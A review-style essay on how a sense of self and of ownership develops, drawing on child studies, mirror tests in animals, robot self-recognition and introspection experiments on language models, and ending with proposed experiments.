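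Children start saying "mine" at around two, often while pulling on a toy. In 1983 Laura Levine reported that two-year-old boys with a clearer sense of self claimed toys more when they played with another boy. She judged their sense of self partly by mirror recognition and their use of pronouns, and thought they might be claiming toys to define themselves in relation to the other boy. But a two-year-old who shouts "mine!" may mean only that he wants the toy or wants to keep holding it.

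Preschool children use one rule that separates owning a thing from holding it. In 2008 Ori Friedman and Karen Neary told children simple stories in which one child played with a toy and then another child did. When asked whose toy it was, three- and four-year-olds tended to pick the child who had it first. They were judging between two other people, so they couldn't have been claiming the toy for themselves.

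Federico Rossano, Hannes Rakoczy and Michael Tomasello (2011) examined whether young children expect others to respect ownership. Two- and three-year-olds watched a man take an object for himself and try to throw it away. The object belonged to him, to the child or to a third person. Children of both ages often protested when the object was their own. Only the three-year-olds protested more when it belonged to the third person than when it belonged to the man.

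A two-year-old who objects to losing her own hat may just want it back. The three-year-olds who protested on someone else's behalf had lost nothing, and they weren't just objecting to waste, because the taker tried to throw away his own things too. They seem to have understood that people should respect a claim even when they don't want to. The younger children might have understood this too but been too shy or too slow to object, so the age at which children first protest is only an upper limit on the age at which they understand.

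A further test could separate control from possession. A toddler would steer a remote-controlled car that belonged either to her or to another child, and a puppet would then carry it off. If the sense of possession develops from control, she should protest equally in both cases. If it depends on who has a claim to the car, she should object on her own behalf when the car is hers, but on the other child's behalf, or not at all, when it isn't.

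### Why anyone respects a claim

The biologist John Maynard Smith showed how respect for first possession could arise without any concept of property. Suppose two animals want something worth V, and the loser of a fight loses C through injury. If both always fight, each gains (V − C)/2 on average. If both follow the rule "fight if you had it first, otherwise give way", they never fight, and each gains V/2 on average because each has it first half the time.

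An animal that always fought when all the others followed the rule would gain V when it had the thing first and (V − C)/2 when it didn't. Its average is

(3V − C)/4,

which is less than V/2 whenever C is greater than V. If V is 2 and C is 4, the animal that always fights gains 0.5, while those that follow the rule gain 1. Once everyone follows the rule, it therefore pays to keep following it, provided that fighting costs more than the thing is worth.

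The anthropologist Pascal Boyer proposed in *Ownership Psychology as a Cognitive Adaptation* (2023) that human intuitions about ownership come from two systems that evolved for other purposes. One, for competition over resources, responds to signs that a person is connected to a thing, such as having found it first or worked on it, and makes people want to keep what they have. The other, for cooperation, makes people reluctant to provoke others whose goodwill they need. Boyer thinks these systems together produce the feeling that a thing belongs to someone, without any special concept of ownership. People add explicit rules and laws later.

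This conflicts with the view that people have an informal theory of ownership, which Shaylene Nancekivell, Ori Friedman and Susan Gelman defended in 2019. They argue that people use ownership to draw many connected conclusions. People who know who owns a dog, for instance, can infer who may sell it and who should pay if it bites someone. It is hard to see how motives for competing and cooperating could produce all these conclusions by themselves. Boyer can reply that many of them come from explicit rules that people learn from their culture. But three-year-olds who protest on someone else's behalf are difficult for him to explain, since they have no stake in the object. He would have to say that they already benefit from living among people who leave each other's things alone, and that this benefit is enough to make them object.

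Whichever view is right, possession presupposes others who could claim the same thing. A woman alone on an island could use everything there and protect her food from the rain, but calling the food hers would make no difference until someone else could take it or leave it alone. An agent therefore can't learn this part of what "mine" means before it can recognise other agents, though it could learn alone which hand it feels and moves. It can compete with others without seeing them as the same kind of thing as itself, but it probably has to see them that way to understand that the rule protecting its own things also protects theirs.

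### Ownership as a number

A 2026 preprint treats ownership and agency as separate factors in learning. Han (2026), in *From Detecting Agency to Doing Work*, starts from Ye's finding that a small network can detect its own effects, and asks when such effects should change an agent's behaviour for good. The rule is

lasting change = learning rate × own × agency × salience × direction of the update,

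where own, agency and salience each lie between 0 and 1. Salience is how much the outcome matters. Because the rule multiplies them, an event that scores zero on any one of them changes nothing. If the rule averaged them instead, an event with scores of 0, 1 and 1 would still get two-thirds of the full effect.

In the main experiment, a network of simulated spiking neurons chose between actions, and the most comfortable action did harm later. After training, the network avoided the harmful action in 96% of cases. It still avoided that action in 92% of cases when Han erased its record of individual episodes. The figure fell to zero without the agency factor, and also when Han shuffled the ownership labels, even though shuffling them left the network's measured agency unchanged.

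That is weaker evidence than it looks that ownership and agency are separate, because the network doesn't work out the ownership factor itself. The program supplies a label for whose event it was, and the factor is 1 if the label matches the action taken and 0 if it doesn't. The network has no touch or joint signals from which to find a body, and nobody else claims anything, so the factor measures neither body ownership nor possession. Shuffling the labels reversed the network's estimates of which action was risky. This suggests that the label determines which action the network learns about, so wrong labels would be expected to impair learning.

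Multiplying by agency also seems wrong for a body. If a visitor steps on an infant's foot, the foot is the infant's but the infant didn't cause the event, so agency is zero and, under the rule, the infant would learn nothing lasting from it. Han doesn't claim that the rule covers every kind of learning. The preprint has a single author, who hasn't yet released the code.

### Separating control from feeling in infants

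Kalckert and Ehrsson separated control from feeling in adults, who already knew their own bodies. An experiment could do the same in infants of about five months, who are still learning about theirs. The infant would sit with its legs out of sight and watch two pictures of legs side by side. A light motorised frame would gently move the infant's legs part of the time and leave them free the rest.

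The legs on the left would move only when the infant kicked, and always in the opposite direction, so the infant would control those legs without feeling a matching movement. The legs on the right would move exactly as the frame moved the infant's legs, and the picture would go blank whenever the infant kicked, so the infant would feel those movements without controlling them. After a few minutes, with the infant's legs at rest, a ball would appear to swoop towards the legs in one of the pictures, and the experimenters would record whether the infant drew back its own legs. A comparison group of infants who had seen only a stranger's unrelated legs would show how much any swooping ball startles infants.

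If the self begins as whatever the agent controls, infants should draw back more when the ball threatens the legs on the left. If it begins as whatever the agent feels and sees together, they should draw back more when the ball threatens the legs on the right. If they reacted to neither, but infants in another group who both controlled the legs and felt matching movements did react, then infants of this age would need both kinds of evidence before treating legs as their own.

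## Which comes first, and what the tests show

Theorists disagree about whether children understand themselves or other people first. Simulation theorists expect a child to know its own mind before other people's. George Herbert Mead and Alan Dix expect the child to understand other people first, while Alison Gopnik, John Barresi and Chris Moore expect it to understand both at about the same time. Watching whether infants flinch from a swooping ball could show how they find their own bodies, but not which of these views is right. The views do lead to different predictions about two things that researchers have measured.

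| Which comes first | Children's answers about false beliefs | What infants remember |
|---|---|---|
| Self | Right about their own before other people's | Mainly what they saw themselves |
| Others | Right about other people's before their own | Mainly what others attended to |
| Neither | Right about both at about the same age | No clear prediction |

### Pencils in a sweet box

In 1988 Gopnik and Janet Astington showed children aged three to five a sweets box that turned out to hold pencils. They then closed the box and asked what another child, who hadn't looked inside, would think was in it. They also asked what the children themselves had thought before they looked. Three-year-olds often answered "pencils" to both questions. Older children did better on both, and if anything they found the question about themselves harder.

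In 2001, Henry Wellman, David Cross and Julanne Watson pooled 178 studies of false belief. Children did about equally well on questions about their own beliefs and someone else's, and they improved on both at about the same ages. These results contradict the prediction that children get their own false beliefs right first. They also contradict the prediction that children get other people's right first, unless the small difference in 1988 counts as support for it.

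A simulation theorist can reply that the question about oneself concerns a past belief. A girl who has seen the pencils no longer thinks there are sweets in the box, so she can't find that belief by attending to her own mind now. She has to set aside what she knows, just as she does when judging what a friend would think. This reply seems right, so the studies count only against the idea that children have a reliable private record of what they used to think. Children might still know what they want or feel at this moment before they know what anyone else wants or feels.

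### Toddlers and mistaken people

Infants can't answer questions, so researchers watch where they look. In 2007 Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra showed two-year-olds a film of a person who had the wrong idea of where an object was. Most of the children looked in advance towards the place where she would mistakenly search. This suggested that children understand other people's false beliefs about two years before they can talk about them.

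Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, repeated the experiment with 160 children aged 24 to 26 months. Southgate and Csibra took part, and the researchers followed the original film and procedure as closely as they could. Only about half the children looked to where the person was about to reach, even when predicting this didn't require them to consider a false belief. Because the film doesn't reliably get two-year-olds to predict where the person will reach, it can't show what they understand about beliefs.

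A much larger collaboration between laboratories, ManyBabies 2, began with the simpler distinction between knowing and not knowing. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 703 adults and 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months. The adults' eye movements differed depending on whether the agent knew something, but the toddlers' did not differ in the way the researchers had predicted. Toddlers in pilot studies had looked ahead to where an agent's goal would take it, so they can anticipate actions. They may not take account of what the agent knows, or they may do so without showing it in their eye movements. The results are in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and the project has yet to test false beliefs.

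Some other experiments with infants still seem to show an understanding of beliefs. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* sets out several explanations. Infants may understand beliefs as well as older children do but be unable to choose the right answer when asked. They may follow a rule such as "people go to where they last saw something". Or they may keep track of what a person has encountered without representing her as believing it. Only the first explanation would mean that children fully understand other people's beliefs well before they understand their own.

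If infants usually don't take a mistaken person's point of view, Southgate's theory that they favour what others attend to has less to explain. But the theory also predicts that infants will sometimes be wrong about where things are because of what somebody else saw.

### Remembering what someone else saw

Manea, Kampis and colleagues (2023), in *An initial but receding altercentric bias in preverbal infants' memory*, tested this prediction with animated films. A conveyor belt carried a ball behind one screen and then behind another. One of the screens then dropped, and there was nothing behind it. An infant who remembers where the ball went should look longer when the ball is missing from behind the second screen. When nobody else was in the film, 8-month-olds did this, although the difference was small and appeared on only one of two measures.

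In the most important version, a woman in the film watched the ball go behind the first screen. A curtain then hid her, and only the infant saw the ball move to the second screen. This time 8-month-olds looked longer when the ball was missing from behind the first screen, as if they expected it to be where she had last seen it. The researchers repeated this version with a second group, for a total of 64 infants. The woman's disappearance doesn't seem to have distracted them, because they watched the ball for about 82% of its second journey whether or not she had been in the film.

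Other results fitted the theory less well. If infants remember best what someone else also sees, they should have remembered the ball's final place when the woman watched it arrive there. But 8-month-olds didn't expect the ball in one place more than the other in any of the three versions of the film that tested this. When Manea and colleagues later reanalysed two of these versions, infants who had divided their attention between the woman and the ball did seem to remember. This analysis wasn't planned, so the result needs a fresh test. At 12 months, infants no longer made the error, but they still showed no correct memory when the woman had missed the move.

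In *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months But Correct Object Memory*, Anna-Lena Tebbe and colleagues tested the same idea by measuring infants' pupils, which widen when something surprises them. In their films, an object moved from one hiding place to another and then came out of either the right place or the wrong one. The pupils of 9-month-olds widened more when the object came out of the right place, but only if an agent had missed the move. By 18 months, infants no longer made this error, and they looked towards the right place before the object came out.

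Tebbe and colleagues also tested Southgate's proposal that the memory error helps infants predict what a mistaken person will do. Infants saw similar films in which the agent reached for the object. Those with a stronger memory error were no better at predicting where she would reach. Eighteen-month-olds expected her to reach for the object's real location even when she couldn't have known it was there. Southgate's prediction failed, but the test was weak because neither age group correctly predicted a mistaken agent's reach.

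### Whose toys does a child remember?

On Southgate's theory, the error should fade as children become aware of themselves. Grosse Wiesmann, Rothmaler and colleagues (2025) tested this using the mark test in *The self-reference memory bias is preceded by an other-reference bias in infancy*. Adults remember things better when those things relate to them, and the researchers asked whether this advantage begins when children recognise themselves in a mirror.

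Researchers gave 73 infants of about 18 months a box of their own and introduced a puppet called Sven, who also had one. An experimenter showed the infants 16 unfamiliar objects one at a time and told them whether each was for them or for Sven. Later, each object appeared on a screen beside a slightly altered version. An infant who consistently looked longer at the original must have remembered it.

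The 37 infants who failed the mark test remembered Sven's objects but showed no memory of their own. The 34 who passed tended to remember their own objects better than Sven's, but the evidence for this was weak, and they didn't reliably remember either set. The two groups were almost the same age (18.8 and 19.0 months on average) and did equally well on a measure of self-control, so general maturity probably doesn't explain the difference. In a second experiment, 82 children aged 20 to 40 months, whose parents had reported that they recognised themselves in mirrors, remembered their own objects but not Sven's.

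This is the best evidence so far for a connection between self-recognition and memory. But Grosse Wiesmann and colleagues had not predicted that infants who failed the mark test would favour Sven's objects. Also, an infant who looks equally at two pictures may remember the original well but find both equally interesting. The study shows only that the two changes go together, not that self-recognition causes the change in memory.

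The ages don't quite match either. Infants stop misremembering the ball's location by 12 months, when hardly any of them pass the mark test, yet some infants still favour Sven's objects at 18 months. Manea and colleagues suggest that early signs of self-awareness may already be present at 12 months. That could be true, but without a way to measure those signs, the theory's supporters could explain a change at almost any age. Tebbe and colleagues looked for a link between the memory error and the mark test at 18 months, but had too few infants to tell whether there was one.

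Even if further studies confirm the whole pattern, they would show that awareness of other people comes before a concept of oneself, not before the minimal self. The 8-month-olds who misplace the ball are several months older than the infants who kick to move a mobile. The argument also relies on the mark test to identify which infants have a concept of themselves.

### What it takes to touch the mark

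In 1972 the psychologist Beulah Amsterdam put rouge on the noses of infants aged 3 to 24 months and placed them before a mirror. She tested 88 infants in all. Between about 6 and 12 months they treated the reflection as a playmate. Many became wary of it in their second year, and at 20 to 24 months 65% recognised themselves. Gordon Gallup had published his test of chimpanzees two years earlier, in 1970. To pass either version, a subject has to do five things:

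1. Notice the mark in the mirror.
2. Take the reflection to be its own.
3. Work out where on its own face the mark is.
4. Care enough about the mark to touch it.
5. Feel free to do so in front of whoever is there.

Only the second step is self-recognition, and a subject that fails at any of the others will look as if it doesn't recognise itself.

In 2011, Tanya Broesch and colleagues tested 82 Kenyan children between 18 months and six years old, and only two touched the mark. Many of the others stood still and stared at their reflections. The researchers also tested three- and four-year-olds in Fiji, Saint Lucia, Grenada and Peru, and far fewer touched the mark than in the United States and Canada. It is hard to believe that nearly all Kenyan five-year-olds lack a concept of themselves. The children may have been unsure whether they were allowed to remove something an adult had put there.

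Failing the test can be very weak evidence that a child doesn't recognise itself. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half the children in each of two places recognise themselves, and 2% of the others touch the mark by chance. In one place, 80% of those who recognise themselves touch the mark, so a child who doesn't touch it has a 17% chance of recognising itself. In the other, children have learned not to interfere with what adults do, so only 5% of those who recognise themselves touch it. A child there who doesn't touch it has a 49% chance of recognising itself, almost the same as the 50% chance before the test.

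Animals may fail the mirror test because they don't care about the mark. The cleaner wrasse is a small fish that eats parasites off other fish. In 2019 Masanori Kohda and colleagues put a brown mark on the throats of four of them, and three scraped their throats after seeing the mark in a mirror. They didn't scrape when the mark was transparent or the mirror was absent. By 2022 the researchers had tested 18 fish with brown marks, and 17 had passed, but fish ignored blue or green marks. Brown marks look like parasites, so the fish had a reason to get rid of them. Critics reply that seeing a mark that looks like a parasite might make a fish scrape itself even if it doesn't recognize its reflection. The tests with transparent marks rule out irritation alone as the cause of the scraping, but they don't rule out this explanation.

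### Finding the place on one's own face

Monkeys may fail the mirror test because they can't connect the place they see with a place they feel. In 2015 Liangtang Chang and colleagues sat rhesus macaques in front of a mirror and shone a laser bright enough to irritate the skin on their faces. The monkeys learned to touch the spot. After two to five weeks they also touched spots of light and dye they couldn't feel. Back in their cages, five of the seven trained monkeys used a mirror to examine parts of their bodies they couldn't otherwise see. Four monkeys that had spent time with mirrors but had no training did neither.

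The researchers rewarded the monkeys for touching what they saw in the mirror, which explains well enough why they touched the spots. But the monkeys also examined themselves, which nobody had trained them to do. The training seems to have taught them a connection between sight and touch that they then used in new ways. This doesn't show that they gained a concept of themselves, because a person can use a mirror to find a crumb on her chin without thinking about what sort of creature she is.

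Human infants may get similar training from touching their own faces. In an experiment that Lisa Chinn and colleagues reported in 2024, infants who practised reaching for small vibrating patches on their faces passed the mark test earlier than infants who hadn't practised. The practice involved neither a mirror nor any teaching about identity. If such practice can change when an infant passes, the usual age of 18 to 24 months depends partly on how well infants can find a place on their own skin. This supports the view that recognising oneself builds on feeling one's own body. It also means researchers can't assume that a child acquires a concept of itself on the day it first passes.

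*Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles* (Newen and Montemayor, 2025) accepts mirror self-recognition as a test of reflective self-consciousness that doesn't need language. It pairs this with a memory test, in which an animal sees a picture and after a delay has to pick it out from four. The animal can decline the test and take a small, certain reward instead of a larger one that it gets only if it chooses correctly. In the best-known version, by Robert Hampton in 2001, rhesus monkeys declined more often after long delays, as if they could tell when they had forgotten. Rhesus monkeys don't pass the mirror test without training, so the two tests probably measure different abilities, one concerned with the body and the other with memory, rather than a single capacity for reflective self-consciousness.

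### A robot facing its double

A robot can pass a test of self-recognition that doesn't involve a mark at all. Lanillos, Pages and Cheng (2020), in *Robot self/other distinction*, placed a humanoid robot in front of a mirror or another robot of the same model. The two looked alike, so the robot had to rely on movement. It replaced the question "is that me?" with "did I cause what I'm seeing?" and worked towards an answer as follows:

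1. It waves its hand left and right, with random pauses so that the movement has no regular rhythm.
2. It learns to predict where a moving hand will appear, given the positions of its own joints.
3. It compares each prediction with what it sees, and also checks whether the direction of movement fits its own action.
4. It adds up the evidence and updates the probability that it is looking at itself.

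In a simplified form, the update is

new probability = old probability + K × (latest estimate − old probability),

where K sets how quickly the robot changes its mind. Suppose K is 0.1 and the probability starts at 0. If every estimate is 1, the probability rises to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.27, and reaches 0.65 after ten updates. A single mismatch pulls it down again. The robot therefore doesn't decide on the strength of one lucky match.

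Lanillos and colleagues put the robot in ten positions before the mirror and ran ten trials in each. It needed about ten seconds to learn how its arm moved in the reflection, and it identified itself every time. When it faced the other robot, it couldn't learn any connection between its own movements and what it saw, because the other robot made the same movements at different times, and it concluded each time that this wasn't itself. It also correctly rejected a person who tried to copy it.

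A person who copied the robot perfectly would have fooled it. The researchers had also trained one part of the program beforehand to recognise how the robot's own hand movements change its view, and the program could follow only one moving patch. The robot couldn't pass the original mark test, because nothing in it connected a place on the reflection with a touch. Like Egan's orphan with the fourth citizen, it could find the thing that moved with it without knowing what sort of thing it was.

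The robot's estimate of where its own arm was sometimes shifted towards the other robot's hand, and the robot then moved its arm as if it were copying, though nobody had programmed it to imitate. A learner might therefore copy others because it hasn't yet separated their movements from its own. If some newborns do imitate, this explanation would differ from Andrew Meltzoff's, and it wouldn't require them to register that anyone is like them.

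### A robot that describes itself

In *Sensorimotor Self-Recognition in Multimodal Large Language Model–Driven Robots*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested a system that, unlike the robot in front of the mirror, began with a great deal of knowledge about the world. They sent the readings from a small wheeled robot to Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model that also handles images. At each step the model received a camera picture, the robot's position and speed, its distance from obstacles and a summary of the model's earlier answers. The model then had to state what kind of thing it was, how big it was, how it moved and what was around it.

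The model first described itself as a "static sensing unit", which scored 0 out of 5. Later answers described a mobile indoor robot that navigated by itself. The scores for what kind of thing it was soon rose to about 4 and averaged 3.27. The average was 3.37 for movement, 3.14 for size and 2.59 for the surroundings. The score for size was generous, since the estimates were wrong by 41% to 56%. Without the camera, the score for what kind of thing it was fell to 1.66, and the model often described itself as a drone. Without the summary of earlier answers, scores jumped between 0 and 5.

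The prompt gave the model more information than one would guess from these scores. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues replaced technical words with vaguer ones, such as "sources of information" for sensors, and gave an absurd sample answer about a flying whale. But their description of the answer format listed a robot, a car and a human being as examples of what the thing might be. They also ruled out the answer "unknown", so the model had to guess. Another copy of Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the answers, and it may have rated answers from the same model more highly than a person would.

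A more basic problem is that a separate navigation program, not the language model, moved the robot, so the model had no commands to compare with what followed. It had to work out what sort of thing would produce these readings, and it could have done the same for a stranger's robot. A simple control would be to give the model a recording and ask, "What kind of thing made this?" If it scored as well, the word "self" in the original question would have added nothing. John Perry could accurately describe the shopper with the torn sack before realizing that he was that shopper, and the model could likewise describe the robot accurately without recognizing it as itself.

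Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also infer from a statistical model of the scores that the system must recognise what kind of thing it is before it can understand how it moves. They expect the reverse in infants, who don't start with knowledge of the world. Recognising what it is first makes sense for a system that has read about robots, since it can reason from "robot" to "wheels". But the researchers chose the direction of each link between scores, and the analysis estimates only how strong those links are. It doesn't show what would happen if they changed one score and left the rest alone.

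Language models learn from human writing, so they can talk fluently about selves whether or not they represent their own states. In 2025 Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic tested for such representations by inserting the pattern for a concept, such as an ocean, into a model's internal activity and asking whether it noticed an unusual thought. The best model detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials, before it had written anything that could have given the concept away. Another group, led by Jan Betley, trained models to make risky choices without ever using words such as "risk", and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. In both experiments the answers depended on the particular model's own state or training, not just on what people usually say about themselves. The answers were often wrong, though, and a model that can report one of its states needn't represent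 itself as one agent among others.

### Changing the order

Nobody can raise a child who never meets other people or never feels its own body, but researchers can do the equivalent with artificial agents. Networks that learn in stages already exist, although nobody built them to compare self with others. A fair experiment would place simulated agents with bodies in a shared room and divide their training into three parts:

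- They move about alone and learn what they control and feel.
- They watch other agents pursue goals and sometimes make mistakes.
- They play with agents that look at them, answer them and name them.

One group would go through these parts in the order listed, another would watch others before it ever moved, and a third would do everything at once. Further groups would skip one part and spend the time on the other two, so that every agent had the same amount of experience. The researchers would run each version many times from different random starting points, because a single run can succeed by luck. They would also have to avoid giving the agents a channel or label already marked "self".

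After training, each agent would see a mark on its body in a mirror, identify another agent's false belief and one it had held itself, and hear a warning that named one agent, moving only if the name was its own. If agents understand others by drawing on their own experience, those that had never moved should do badly at identifying other agents' false beliefs. If a sense of self comes from interacting with others, agents that had never played with anyone should predict others well but fail to respond to their own names, even after researchers taught them which sounds were names. If both orders worked equally well, the order in which infants develop might reflect only what they are able to do first, such as watching before they can walk.

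Researchers could combine two infant experiments they have already run separately. From about 14 months, half the infants would practise touching vibrating patches on their own faces, and the other half would touch the same patches on a doll. Every few weeks, both groups would take the mark test and the memory test with Sven's toys. If practice helps infants form a concept of themselves, those who touched their own faces should pass the mark test and start remembering their own toys earlier than the doll group. If they pass the mark test earlier but still remember only Sven's toys, the practice has taught them where their noses are, and recognising themselves in a mirror does not change whose toys they remember.
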